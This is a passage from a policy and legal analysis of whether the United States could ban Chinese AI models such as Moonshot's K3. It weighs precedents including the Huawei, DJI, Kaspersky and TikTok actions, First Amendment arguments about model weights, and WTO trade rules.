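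By mid-June 2026 carriers had certified 53 of the programme's 126 projects (42%) as complete, according to the FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026). Only 13 had been complete in December 2025, as Broadband Breakfast's *Nearly Half of Rip and Replace Projects Done, FCC Tells Congress* (2026) noted. Money seems to have been the main obstacle, since completions jumped after full funding reached the carriers in spring 2025. Most carriers had until 8 May 2026 to finish, and the FCC gave extensions to most of those that missed the deadline.

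Carriers faced obstacles besides money. In the latest round of updates to the FCC, about 35% reported trouble getting replacement equipment, 15% a shortage of workers, 15% bad weather and 11% delays with permits or site access. These problems come from replacing equipment at remote towers, and a company that replaces an AI model would face almost none of them.

One advantage of the programme over a model ban is that the FCC knows fairly well how much equipment is left. Carriers listed it when they applied and must certify its removal, and inspectors can visit the sites. In May the FCC proposed a $14,000 fine for a company that had refused to let inspectors in.

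### DJI's drones

On 22 December 2025 the FCC added every foreign-made drone to the Covered List, along with the main components. It also listed equipment from two Chinese companies by name, Autel and DJI, the world's largest drone maker. Because DJI is named, it can't escape the listing by moving production to the United States or licensing its designs to an American partner.

The listing applied only to new models, as the FCC (2026) explained in a January fact sheet. Shops could keep importing and selling models the FCC had already authorised, and owners could keep flying them. The same day, the FCC exempted drones that the Defense Department had cleared and those that met a "Buy American" standard, both until January 2027. It exempted toy drones in June.

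The restriction's main effect so far has been to freeze DJI's American range as it stood at the end of 2025. It has also encouraged the sale of DJI products under other names. In July 2026 the FCC's *Prohibiting the Importation and Marketing of Certain Covered UAS* (2026) named eight little-known companies, including Fikaxo, WaveGo and Xtra, that it suspected of selling copies of DJI products under their own brands. According to press reports, Xtra's devices contained DJI's code. None of the eight answered the FCC's letters. The FCC then put on hold the codes they need to apply for new authorisations, and proposed banning the import and sale of the models it had already approved. Under the proposal, owners could still fly what they had bought, according to a lawyer's summary in sUAS News' *Rupprecht Law* (2026).

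The proposal also covered XAG, a Chinese maker of farm drones. XAG had asked for more time to answer two questions because Chinese export controls might forbid it to reply, and the FCC rejected that as an excuse. A Chinese AI lab might well give the same reason if an American agency asked about its training data.

Later that month the FCC proposed to end sales of some authorised drones because of their capabilities. The proposal would cover DJI models with thermal cameras, laser scanners or spraying equipment, according to *The FCC wants to ban DJI drones it already approved* (Popa, 2026). A separate FCC (2026) proposal, on Anzu Robotics, is closer to the AI case because Anzu, an American company, has sold drones based on a licensed DJI design, much as Anysphere built Composer 2 on a Moonshot model. The FCC does not appear to have made a final decision on any of these proposals by early December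 2026.

### Kaspersky's antivirus software

Kaspersky is the closest precedent for AI models because customers usually download its software. Federal agencies were ordered to remove it in 2017. In August 2021 the Justice Department asked the Commerce Department to examine sales to everyone else, and in June 2024 Commerce banned them. This was the first prohibition under the ICTS rules, according to the law firm Covington (2024).

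The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security based its *Final Determination* (2024) on concerns that Russian law obliges Kaspersky to help Russian intelligence and that antivirus software has full access to the computer it protects. How well the software caught viruses did not affect the decision. Kaspersky could have copied customers' files, installed malware or held back an update before an attack. It offered to change its American staffing and operations, but the bureau concluded that this would not stop employees in Russia from reaching customers' computers.

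Commerce imposed the ban in two stages. From 20 July 2024 Kaspersky could not make new agreements with Americans. From 29 September it could not send updates to existing American customers or run the cloud service that checks suspicious files for them. That stage also barred Americans from reselling Kaspersky software or building it into their own products, as some companies had done under other brand names.

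The US Commerce Department urged customers to stop using Kaspersky software but did not penalise those who kept their copies. It didn't need to force them to switch, because antivirus software identifies much malware from a list of known threats, which quickly goes out of date without new entries. *BIS's OICTS issues first Final Determination prohibiting Russian Kaspersky software* (Crosby, 2024) gave the end of updates as the main practical warning for users.

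Kaspersky closed its American business and transferred its customers to UltraAV, an antivirus product from the American company Pango. In September 2024 many Windows users found that Kaspersky had replaced its own program with UltraAV, and some complained that it had not asked them. Kaspersky could do this because it had the deep access to customers' computers that had alarmed Commerce.

| Product | How the government controlled it | What happened to copies in use |
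|---|---|---|
| Huawei and ZTE network equipment | Federal contracts and FCC authorisation | 53 of 126 funded removal projects complete by June 2026 |
| DJI drones | FCC authorisation of new models | Owners can keep flying them |
| Kaspersky antivirus | Ban on sales, updates and resale | Updates ended after about three months, and Kaspersky moved many customers to UltraAV |

### What the bans depended on

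The bans applied mainly to companies that would lose money if they ignored them. Before the June order, one dealer told the FCC that it held $500,000 of Hikvision inventory, and another said Hikvision products brought in all its revenue. Such businesses usually obey import rules because they have premises, inventory and customers to lose. Moonshot, by contrast, earns nothing when an American downloads K3, and most of its assets are beyond the reach of US authorities.

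But some American companies do make money from K3's weights, and Commerce could ban them from doing so. The Kaspersky determination is a useful model because it prohibited resale and integration by Americans as well as sales by Kaspersky. A similar ban could stop DeepInfra from selling access to Chinese models, and Anysphere from building its next coding model on one. The ICTS rules also require a foreign interest in property, which Commerce might show in the same way as it did for Kaspersky. It relied partly on the fact that AO Kaspersky Lab, a Russian company in the group, held the rights to the software, which Americans often used under a licence. Moonshot likewise offers K3 under its own licence.

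Airbnb would be harder to deal with because it runs Qwen for its own purposes. It resembles the customers who kept using Kaspersky after the ban, and Commerce took no action against them. The ICTS rules would allow a ban on use, but Commerce has no precedent for enforcing one against thousands of companies that never bought anything.

The FCC could also act against Huawei and DJI because their devices needed its authorisation. No American agency has to approve software before people can use it, so there is no approval to withhold from K3. But the FCC has some power over software inside devices. After the Kaspersky ban, it added equipment with built-in Kaspersky antivirus software to the Covered List. If Commerce banned Moonshot's models, the FCC could probably refuse to authorise a phone or robot with one installed.

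Physical products also wear out, so a ban on new imports shrinks the number in use even if nobody enforces removal. Drones crash or their batteries fail, and carriers eventually replace their radios. But an American who has a copy of K3's weights can use them indefinitely and make more copies without importing anything.

Models are also easier to stockpile than equipment. The FCC made its June order effective ten days after publication because a longer delay would have encouraged importers to rush in stock. But it had proposed the ban in March and had to allow at least 30 days for comments, which gave importers time to stock up. A dealer needs money and a warehouse to do that, while K3 would take about six hours to download on a one-gigabit connection.

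The Kaspersky ban worked so quickly because the software had an update channel. K3's weights don't have one, so a company that downloaded them in July would get the same answers from them after a ban. Moonshot's API, however, depends on its maker even more than Kaspersky's software did, because every answer comes from Moonshot's servers. If Moonshot obeyed a ban on the API, American customers would lose access on the day it took effect.

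Officials don't always want to cut off updates, either. In July 2026 the FCC (2026) proposed letting makers of listed foreign drones and routers modify them so that installed devices keep receiving software updates. A router without security fixes is easier to hack, so ending updates could create the kind of danger the ban was meant to prevent, a trade-off that doesn't arise with self-hosted weights.

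### Would it be enough to ban new models?

A ban on new versions may well work faster for AI than it did for network equipment. A carrier can use the same radio for ten years or more, whereas Moonshot released K3 about a year after K2. At that pace, a company limited to the Chinese models it already had would be three or four generations behind after 44 months, the time the FCC took to stop sales of older Huawei equipment. Switching is also easier, since companies like DoorDash can replace most of their Chinese models quickly.

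The argument is strongest for companies that need the best model available, such as makers of coding tools. Anysphere could not sell a product based on K3 for long if its rivals had a much better model. Large companies' lawyers would also tell them to obey the ban, even if the government was unlikely to catch them.

It is weaker for routine work. A model that sorts support requests well enough this year will probably still do so in 2028, and its owner can retrain it on newer data without the developer's help. Old models still dominate downloads on Hugging Face, though partly because software fetches them automatically.

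The effect of a ban would also depend on whether American developers released open models better than K3. If they did, many companies would switch without a ban. If they didn't, each new Chinese release would give companies a stronger reason to look for a way around the ban, or to use a foreign product that contained the new model.

Commerce would also have to act quickly. The ICTS rules normally allow 180 days for a review, but the Kaspersky case took nearly three years from the Justice Department's request to the final ban. At that speed, an investigation of K3 that began in July 2026 would end around May 2029, when few companies might still want K3. Commerce could avoid this problem by banning all of a company's models, as it did with Kaspersky's antivirus and cybersecurity products. A ban on Moonshot's models would cover K3's successors from the day of their release.

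## What did the bans on foreign apps achieve, and would courts allow one on weights?

App bans can cut people off from a foreign company's servers if the government enforces them. India removed TikTok almost overnight in 2020. The United States passed a law against the same app in 2024, but President Trump declined to enforce it for a year while he arranged a sale. Regulators in Italy, South Korea and Germany have since acted against DeepSeek's chatbot, but not against its weights. Their main complaint was that personal data was going to China, and a company that runs the model on its own machines doesn't have to send any there.

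American courts haven't decided whether weights count as speech under the First Amendment. They would probably uphold a ban on Moonshot's own app, and they might uphold a ban on American companies selling access to K3. A ban on publishing or downloading weights would be the hardest to defend on free-speech grounds.

### How the TikTok law works

TikTok had about 170 million American users in 2024, when Congress passed the *Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act*. The law applies to businesses that help distribute, maintain or update a banned app, either through a marketplace such as Apple's App Store or by providing internet hosting. The attorney general can't use it against individual users. A business that breaks the law faces a penalty of up to $5,000 for every American who got or updated the app as a result. If Apple had kept offering TikTok and 10 million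 Americans had updated it through the App Store, the maximum penalty would have been $50 billion.

The act named TikTok and its Chinese owner, ByteDance, and gave them 270 days, until 19 January 2025, to complete a "qualified divestiture". The president had to determine that the sale would end Chinese control. The sale also had to rule out any operational relationship with the old owner, including cooperation on the algorithm that chooses each user's videos.

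The president can also designate other apps, but only if they have more than a million monthly users and a foreign adversary controls the company. Any company headquartered in China meets the control test. The president must publish a notice and send Congress a report at least 30 days before deciding, and the ban begins 270 days after the decision.

Moonshot's Kimi app might escape a ban because Congress wrote the law's test for social media. The test requires that users be able to see what other users have made, and conversations with a chatbot are normally private. Some chatbots let people share a conversation through a link, and the government could argue that this meets the test. Moonshot could respond by removing the feature.

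Weights are further outside the act, which covers websites and applications that a foreign-controlled company operates. Moonshot doesn't operate the copies of K3 that American cloud companies run. But Congress could extend the act to weights with little redrafting, because its definition of internet hosting already includes file hosting, which describes Hugging Face fairly well.

### A year without enforcement

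On 17 January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the act in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025). TikTok switched off its American service the next evening, and Apple and Google removed the app from their stores. People who already had the app lost access too, because the videos come from TikTok's servers. Wiggin and Dana's *Supreme Court Update* (2025) reports that the service was back before many users noticed it was gone, after Trump, who was about to take office, had promised to protect the companies from penalties.

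In the week before the deadline, hundreds of thousands of Americans joined the Shanghai-based social network RedNote, another Chinese app. Justice Neil Gorsuch acknowledged this weakness in the ban in his opinion on the case, writing that a determined adversary may "just seek to replace one lost surveillance application with another".

The act lets the president delay a ban once, for up to 90 days, if he certifies to Congress that binding agreements for a sale are in place. Trump had no such agreements, but on his first day in office he ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the act for 75 days, and he then renewed the order four times. This was legally doubtful, because under the act the attorney general "shall" pursue violations. Apple and Google restored the app only on 13 February, after Attorney General Pam Bondi had assured them in writing that they wouldn't be liable. In September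 2025, five days after Trump renewed his order, the Justice Department updated its *Foreign Adversary Apps* web page, which assigns enforcement to the National Security Division.

The sale closed in January 2026. The software company Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX each took 15% of a new joint venture that runs the American app. ByteDance kept 19.9%, just under the 20% stake at which the act treats a company as Chinese-controlled. The venture is supposed to retrain the recommendation algorithm on American data, while ByteDance keeps the advertising and shopping businesses. Techdirt's *The Corrupt, Xenophobic Hysteria Behind The 'TikTok Ban' Will Soon Be Mirrored* (2026) criticizes the sale as a handover to "Trump's billionaire friends" and predicts that American AI policy will go the same way.

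The act gave Washington leverage over ByteDance, which had resisted a sale since 2020 and gave up most of the American app only after Congress threatened access to its largest Western market. But selling Moonshot's American business would not affect K3, because the weights would be the same whoever owned the company.

### Where India's TikTok users went

India banned TikTok and 58 other Chinese apps on 29 June 2020, two weeks after Indian and Chinese soldiers fought on the countries' Himalayan border. The government accused the apps of secretly sending users' data to servers abroad. It used a section of the Information Technology Act that lets officials order both internet providers and app stores to block a service, so TikTok stopped working even on phones that already had it. TikTok had about 200 million users in India, more than in any other country outside China.

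After India banned TikTok, most of the audience went to two American services, Instagram and YouTube. Instagram launched its copy of TikTok, Reels, in India nine days after the ban, and YouTube began testing Shorts there that September. Indian startups' replacements, including Moj and Josh, signed up tens of millions of people but ended up with less of the audience. An American ban on Chinese models would be better placed to help domestic companies, since the strongest substitutes are already American. It might still disappoint the companies that lobbied for it, because a developer who loses access to Qwen may pick another free model instead of a paid one.

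### DeepSeek's chatbot in Europe and South Korea

On 28 January 2025, eight days after DeepSeek released R1, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked the company what personal data its chatbot collected, whether that data was stored on servers in China, and whether DeepSeek had scraped the web for training data. The company had 20 days to reply, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Data protection authority requested DeepSeek to provide information*.

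Garante privacy's *Intelligenza artificiale* (2025) reports that the two Chinese companies behind the DeepSeek chatbot said they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The authority called the reply "entirely unsatisfactory" and ordered them the same day to stop processing Italian users' data. Roberta Romano, writing on the Italian law site Diritti Comparati, lists the grounds as an inadequate privacy policy, the storage of data in China in breach of security rules, and the failure to appoint a representative in the EU. The app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores before the order.

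South Korea's privacy regulator took a milder approach and got more cooperation. It suspended new downloads of DeepSeek's app on 15 February 2025, but existing users could keep using it, and the website stayed open. In April the regulator found that DeepSeek had passed users' prompts to a ByteDance affiliate without consent. DeepSeek stopped the transfers and rewrote its privacy policy, and the app returned to Korean stores on 28 April.

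Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, asked DeepSeek in May 2025 to withdraw its app or meet European conditions for sending data to China. It did neither, so in June she reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the EU's Digital Services Act. Companies must review the reported content and make a decision, but a report alone doesn't require them to remove it.

These regulators enforce data protection law, which gives them power over whoever handles people's data. In each country, R1's weights remained available on Hugging Face under a licence that lets anyone use them. An Italian company that ran R1 on a server in Milan would handle its customers' data itself, without sending any to DeepSeek.

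Some governments and companies deliberately made the same distinction between apps and weights. India's technology minister said in January 2025 that India would host DeepSeek's models on its own servers, though its ban on TikTok remained. Microsoft offered DeepSeek's R1 on its cloud service that month. In May its president, Brad Smith, told senators that employees were not allowed to use DeepSeek's app, because of where the data went and the risk of Chinese propaganda in the answers. Microsoft could control where the data went by hosting the model. The propaganda risk is partly in the weights, although Smith said Microsoft had modified the model to reduce harmful effects.

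European regulators might one day act against the weights themselves because of how a model was trained. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national authorities, said in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, and that companies deploying a model should check whether the developer trained it unlawfully. On that view, an authority could question the Milan company's use of R1 even if no data left Italy. But the same argument would apply to many American models trained on text from the web, so it would be hard to use against Chinese models alone.

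### What the Supreme Court decided about TikTok

American courts normally apply strict scrutiny to a law that targets speech because of its message. The government must then show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and it usually loses. If a law restricts speech for reasons unrelated to its message, courts apply intermediate scrutiny, which requires the law to serve an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary.

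The appeals court that first heard TikTok's challenge assumed that strict scrutiny applied and still upheld the act. The Supreme Court also upheld it, without dissent. It assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied, though Justice Sonia Sotomayor thought earlier cases left no doubt that it did. The Court then applied intermediate scrutiny, a less demanding test, because the government had a reason unrelated to what people said on TikTok: the app collected data on 170 million Americans, and Chinese law could force ByteDance to hand it over.

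TikTok replied that China had better ways to spy on Americans, but the justices deferred to Congress's prediction. They also rejected the milder alternatives TikTok proposed, such as disclosure requirements and limits on data sharing. Under intermediate scrutiny, the government doesn't have to choose the mildest measure that would work.

The government had also argued that China could secretly adjust the algorithm to change what Americans saw. The Court avoided ruling on this argument by finding that Congress would have passed the act over its data concerns alone. Gorsuch welcomed that restraint, writing, "One man's 'covert content manipulation' is another's 'editorial discretion.'"

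The ruling's reasoning would apply well to a ban on Moonshot's own app or API, because customers type business plans and code into K3, and Moonshot, like ByteDance, is subject to Chinese law. The government could still lose, because the Court stressed TikTok's enormous scale and said that a law aimed at any other speaker would need a separate inquiry.

Without the data argument, officials would need another justification for banning weights, such as hidden flaws or a model's skill at cyberattacks. Both concern what the model does, so a court might well treat them as unrelated to any message. Objecting to the model's politics would be much riskier. Chinese regulators require AI systems to uphold "socialist core values", and Chinese models tend to avoid or slant certain subjects, such as the Tiananmen Square massacre. If Congress banned K3 for that reason, it would be targeting ideas, and courts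 would probably apply strict scrutiny.

The legislative record would therefore matter. In the TikTok case, the justices found that the House committee's report dealt overwhelmingly with data collection. If a report on Chinese models dealt mostly with propaganda, challengers would have the evidence that TikTok lacked.

Other features of the TikTok case would also be hard to reproduce. Officials had negotiated with ByteDance for years before Congress acted, and the act let the company avoid the ban by selling TikTok. The Court called this a conditional ban. A ban on K3's weights would be unconditional unless Congress exempted models that passed a security test. The Court also decided the case without using the government's classified evidence, and Gorsuch warned against secret evidence in general. The ICTS rules allow Commerce to rely on classified intelligence, but courts might strike down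 a ban that depended mainly on it.

### The right to receive foreign material

Moonshot couldn't claim First Amendment rights for what it does in China, because the Supreme Court has held that foreign organisations operating abroad have none. Americans who wanted its models would have to rely on their own right to receive information.

The leading case, *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), also involved material from Beijing. In 1962 Congress told the Post Office to hold foreign mail that officials judged to be communist propaganda, and to deliver it only if the addressee returned a reply card. The Post Office held a copy of the *Peking Review*, a Chinese magazine, addressed to Corliss Lamont, an American pamphlet publisher. The Supreme Court unanimously struck down the rule. Returning a card is a small burden, but Justice William Douglas thought people such as schoolteachers would be afraid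 to ask for something their government had labelled propaganda.

Barthold (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, applies the same right to AI, arguing that Americans may encounter ideas from any source, including a machine, and judge the ideas for themselves.

The government would have two good replies. First, the postal rule singled out mail for its political message, while a ban on all Chinese models would apply equally to one that writes propaganda and one that sorts invoices. Second, the right to receive speech may require a speaker. The Supreme Court said in 1976 that freedom of speech "presupposes a willing speaker", and it is unclear who that would be when a chatbot answers a question. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* gives the example of ChatGPT naming Paul as the best Beatle, an opinion that the user and everyone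 at OpenAI might reject. The article concludes that such answers aren't messages from one human to another, though it accepts that some AI laws could still be unconstitutional.

That reply is weaker than it sounds when applied to a ban on weights. A researcher who downloads K3 to find out how Chinese censorship works is looking for information in the model itself, not for its opinion, and Moonshot published the model willingly.

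### The code cases

The slogan "code is speech" comes from cases about encryption. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, but the State Department refused him permission under its export rules. A federal appeals court ruled for him in 1999, reasoning that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court agreed that the First Amendment protects source code.

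Rozenshtein (2024) explains in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that the precedents are weaker than the slogan "code is speech" suggests. The *Bernstein* ruling has no legal force, because the court withdrew it to rehear the case and the government then settled. It also covered only source code, the version of a program that humans write and read, and not the ones and zeros that a computer runs.

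*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) is probably the best guide to how a court would treat a ban on weights. A hacker magazine had posted a program online that unlocked the copy protection on DVDs. The appeals court agreed that the program was speech but upheld an order against posting it. The judges reasoned that the order targeted what the program did when someone ran it, and that any effect on the exchange of ideas was incidental. So a court could accept that K3's weights are speech and still uphold a ban on them.

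### Are weights expression or a tool?

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thinks weights have an even weaker claim to free speech protection than source code does. A programmer can read a short program and see the idea behind it, but nobody can read billions of numbers that way, and people mostly use weights to make a computer do something.

He also rejects the argument that weights must be speech because they convey information about the model. He borrows a reply from another law professor, Orin Kerr. The best way to explain a new padlock may be to hand it over and let someone take it apart, but if that made the padlock speech, everything would be speech.

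*Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (Paradis, 2024) takes the opposite view. Michel Paradis, a lawyer who teaches at Columbia, distinguishes the algorithms that run a language model from its weights. He regards the algorithms as instructions, which governments have some freedom to regulate, and the weights as data representing a huge body of human writing that the developer has selected and arranged. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give very different answers from one trained on MSNBC transcripts. The Supreme Court protects editors who compile other people's speech, so he thinks it should also protect developers who do the same.

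Paradis also argues that speech can be protected even when people can't read the form it is stored or sent in. Nobody can read the pits on a CD or the pulses in a fibre-optic cable, but they still carry protected speech. Instrumental music is protected too, although it has no literal meaning.

The CD comparison has a limit, which Paradis partly concedes. A CD player reproduces what the musician recorded, but a language model produces new text for each question, and two users can get contradictory answers from the same weights. So it is hard to name the message that a ban on the weights would suppress.

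His point about editors is better, but it helps American developers more than Chinese ones. Moonshot's staff chose K3's training data, and they have no First Amendment rights in China. An American company that retrains a Chinese model makes its own editorial choices. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's model retrained so that it would answer questions on subjects that Chinese censors forbid. A ban on all derivatives of Chinese models would stop Perplexity from publishing R1 1776, and a judge would want a very good reason for that.

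Other writers are just as divided. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) concludes that the First Amendment likely protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, almost the reverse of Paradis's position. According to Zvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #5*, the OpenAI strategist Dean Ball wants lawyers to move beyond "code is speech" and argues that it should matter a lot in court that these are *language* models. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question open but still recommends that any licensing system for weights include free-speech protections.

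My best guess is that courts would reach a compromise like *Corley*, giving weights some protection and applying intermediate scrutiny to laws that target their function.

### Which kind of ban is most exposed?

The legal risk depends heavily on whom a ban applies to. The table runs from the least exposed measure to the most exposed.

| Measure | Main free-speech objection | Government's best answer |
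|---|---|---|
| Ban on Moonshot's own app and API | Users lose access to the model's answers | Their data goes to a company under Chinese law, as with TikTok |
| Ban on American companies selling access to K3 | Few people can run K3 themselves | It regulates a commercial service, and researchers can still get the weights |
| Ban on businesses running Chinese models internally | Some use the model to write to customers in their own name | They can write the same things with another model |
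| Ban on publishing or downloading the weights | It stops people from studying and discussing the model as well as using it | No one can recall the copies later |

A ban on publishing or downloading would affect the people with the strongest free-speech claims, including academics, journalists and developers who publish their own versions. Many of them pose little security risk, and some do work the government should want done, such as a university that probes K3 for hidden triggers. Judges would ask why Congress hadn't exempted such people, since a law fails intermediate scrutiny if it burdens much more speech than necessary.

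Requiring a licence to publish weights could be even harder to defend. Judges are especially suspicious of rules that require official permission before speaking, and the trial judge in Bernstein's case struck down the encryption rules for that reason. Since *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court has expected the censor to decide quickly, go to court promptly and carry the burden of proof. Commerce's ICTS reviews, which normally take up to 180 days, would not meet that standard.

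A ban on commercial hosting is the legally safest of the measures aimed at weights. It would apply to companies such as DeepInfra, which sell computing by the token and don't claim to be expressing anything. The TikTok law also restricted hosting, so the government would have a recent precedent. But it couldn't reuse the argument about data going to China against an American host that sends none there.

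Rozenshtein's reasoning would still give challengers a serious argument. He accepts that the government couldn't ban the sale of a video game merely because nobody can read the game's machine code, and that people may likewise have a right to use AI models. He doubts that this right extends to the weights, since most people use models through the cloud. But a hosting ban would block cloud access, and K3 is too large for almost anyone to run at home. The government could answer that Americans have many other models to choose from, which normally counts in favour of a law that isn't aimed at a message. Its case would be stronger still if the ban covered only hosting for critical services.

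## Would a ban break World Trade Organization rules?

A ban on hosted Chinese models would probably break WTO rules. In 1994 the United States promised WTO members open access to its market for computer services, so it would have to justify a ban under one of the exceptions. In 2022 WTO panels rejected its security defence in disputes over steel tariffs and origin labels. A ban on model weights would be harder to challenge, because it is unclear whether anyone in China is supplying a service when an American company runs its own copy.

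China could win either case and gain little, because the United States could appeal to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the appeal. Retaliation outside the WTO is a greater risk for the United States.

### What the United States and the EU promised

The GATS covers several ways of supplying a service, including cross-border supply, in which the service crosses a border but the supplier and customer do not. The International Trade Administration, a US agency, gives the example of an American architect who sends plans to a client in Singapore. Moonshot supplies its API the same way.

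Under GATS, a member must treat suppliers of almost every service from one WTO country no worse than similar suppliers from any other (most-favoured-nation treatment). Two other commitments apply only to the sectors a member lists in its schedule. Market access means the member won't impose quotas or similar limits, and national treatment means it will treat foreign suppliers as well as its own. A member can write exceptions next to each sector. "None" means it has reserved no limits, and "Unbound" means it has promised nothing.

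The *US services schedule* at the WTO lists "None", meaning no limits, for both market access and national treatment in cross-border computer services. The only computer service it excludes is airline reservation systems. The EU's schedule, which the WTO published in May 2019, has the same entry for nearly every member state it covers. Malta made no commitment, and Cyprus and Poland did not commit fully on maintenance or on the category of other computer services.

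Neither schedule mentions language models. *Data-Driven Platform as Service* (Peng, 2024) explains that most members described their sectors with a 1991 United Nations product list. Scholars still disagree about where a search engine belongs on that list. Data processing is probably the best fit for Moonshot's API, because the customer sends text and a computer abroad returns a result.

The EU added a footnote that could narrow its promise. Under the footnote, application hosting is a computer service, but other services that computers make possible, such as medical care or teaching, are not. A European government could therefore argue that a chatbot for patients provides medical services, on which most member states made no cross-border promise. The argument is weaker for a general-purpose API, because the customer decides how to use it.

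Downloaded weights are a poor fit for the GATS, because no Chinese company supplies a service when DeepInfra or Airbnb runs Qwen. China would have a better claim on behalf of Alibaba than Moonshot, since Alibaba runs cloud data centres in the United States and the GATS also protects foreign companies that sell through a local branch. If a panel decided that weights were goods, China's case would be simple, because the GATT prohibits import bans unless an exception applies. China would probably make claims under both agreements.

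### The internet gambling case

The closest precedent is an American ban on foreign online casinos. In 2003 Antigua and Barbuda, whose casinos took bets from Americans, complained that US federal and state laws shut them out. In its schedule of service commitments, the United States had listed "other recreational services (except sporting)" and entered "None" for limits on cross-border supply. The United States replied that it had regulated remote gambling since colonial times and had never meant to open its market to online casinos.

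The panel held that a promise on cross-border supply covers every means of delivery, including the internet, unless the member excludes one. On appeal, the Appellate Body, the WTO's highest tribunal, agreed that the American promise covered gambling. It also treated a complete ban as a quota of zero, so the United States had broken its market-access promise. Irwin and Weiler (2008), in *Measures Affecting the Cross-Border Supply of Gambling and Betting Services*, point out that a panel would have judged a similar rule on goods under the GATT's national-treatment article, which bars discrimination against imports. For a service covered by a market-access promise, a ban can be a violation even if it treats domestic and foreign suppliers alike. Congress therefore couldn't bring a ban on hosted Chinese models into compliance by extending it to American ones.

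The United States then argued that the laws protected public morals and public order, since online gambling attracts organised crime, money laundering and underage players. The Appellate Body accepted that the three federal laws were necessary for this purpose. But a member that relies on the GATS's general exceptions must also avoid arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination. The defence failed only because another federal law, the Interstate Horseracing Act, appeared to let American companies take remote bets on horse races, and the United States couldn't show that foreign companies had the same right.

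Antigua gained little from winning. The USTR's *Measures Affecting the Cross-Border Supply of Gambling and Betting Services* records that the United States had until April 2006 to comply, and that in March 2007 a second panel found it had not done so. That December an arbitrator put Antigua's losses at $21 million a year, compared with the $3.4 billion Antigua had claimed. Antigua could seek permission to recover the $21 million a year by suspending its protection of American intellectual property. USTR still lists the dispute as pending.

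In 2007 the United States also began to withdraw its promise on gambling. The GATS allows this if the member compensates the countries affected. The United States could try the same with computer services, but it would have to give up much more, because many more countries sell them to Americans and American companies depend on similar promises abroad.

### Do promises from 1994 cover language models?

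Nobody who negotiated the GATS had chatbots in mind, so a government could argue that its commitments don't cover them. China made a similar argument about online music in *China – Publications and Audiovisual Products*, and lost. It had promised to let joint ventures with foreign companies distribute sound recordings, but barred them from doing so over the internet. It argued that online music services were not an established business in China when it joined the WTO in 2001, and that its promise covered only physical recordings.

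The United States replied that online music was a new way of delivering an existing service, and that China's reading would force members to renegotiate their commitments whenever technology changed. In 2010 the Appellate Body ruled against China, reasoning that the meaning of general terms in a schedule can change over time. "Computer and related services" is at least as general as "sound recording distribution services", so China could use the same arguments against the United States in a case about K3.

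The best American reply, which Peng identifies, is that the ruling covers new ways of supplying an old service, but a completely new service may still need new negotiations. There is no settled test for telling the two apart. A song is the same song on a disc or a phone, but no data-processing company in 1994 sold anything like K3. Still, K3 is software that processes text for a customer, and panels have tended to reject governments' narrow readings of their own commitments.

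China has made this kind of complaint once. In October 2020 it told other WTO members that Trump's bans on TikTok and WeChat violated American promises on several services, including computer services. The bans never took effect, and China did not file a formal dispute.

### What can a panel review under the security exception?

Both the GATT and the GATS let a member take any action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security interests, but only if the action concerns nuclear materials or military supplies, or is taken during a "war or other emergency in international relations". The last of these conditions matters most here.

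For decades no panel ruled on what those words mean. When Nicaragua challenged an American trade embargo in 1985, the United States agreed to a panel only on the condition that the panel would not judge the security defence. The first ruling came in 2019, after Ukraine complained that Russia was blocking road and rail cargo going from Ukraine to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Russia replied that only Russia could judge its own security needs.

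In *Russia – Traffic in Transit* (2019), the panel decided that "which it considers" does not extend to the three situations, so the exception is not "totally 'self-judging'" and a panel can decide whether there is an emergency. The panel defined an emergency as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. The member chooses which security interests to protect, but it must do so in good faith, and the measure must have a plausible connection to them. Russia won because its conflict with Ukraine easily met the definition. Crivelli and Pinchis-Paulsen (2021), in *Separating the political from the economic*, expect the ruling to let later panels review abuses of the exception.

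A government can fail the plausibility test, as a 2020 ruling showed. Saudi Arabia had cut ties with Qatar, and a panel accepted that this was an emergency. It allowed measures that kept a Qatari broadcaster from hiring Saudi lawyers. But it rejected the security defence for Saudi Arabia's failure to prosecute a pirate channel that was stealing the broadcaster's programmes, because it found the two unrelated.

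After the Russian ruling, an article from the Canadian Bar Association predicted that Washington would struggle to defend the steel and aluminium tariffs that Trump had imposed under Section 232 in 2018. In December 2022, panels ruled against the tariffs in cases brought by China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey. The United States had pointed to a worldwide glut of steel, but the panels held that this was not an emergency, which requires tensions serious enough to affect how countries deal with each other.

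Later that month another panel ruled on American labeling rules for goods from Hong Kong. After Beijing imposed a national security law on the territory in 2020, the United States required those goods to be labeled "China". The panel accepted that the law had caused real tension but found the situation not grave enough for the exception to apply, partly because the United States and Hong Kong still cooperated and traded in most areas. These appear to be the latest rulings on an American use of the exception.

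The United States rejects these rulings. It argues that "which it considers" governs the entire clause, so that a member decides both what is necessary and whether there is an emergency. After the 2022 rulings, the Biden administration said it would not let panels second-guess American security decisions, and it kept the steel tariffs. The wording allows the American reading, but then the three situations would limit nothing, and any member could justify any tariff by citing security. The panels' reading also has a drawback, since under it three trade specialists decide how dangerous a country's rivals are.

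### A ban on Chinese models and not American ones

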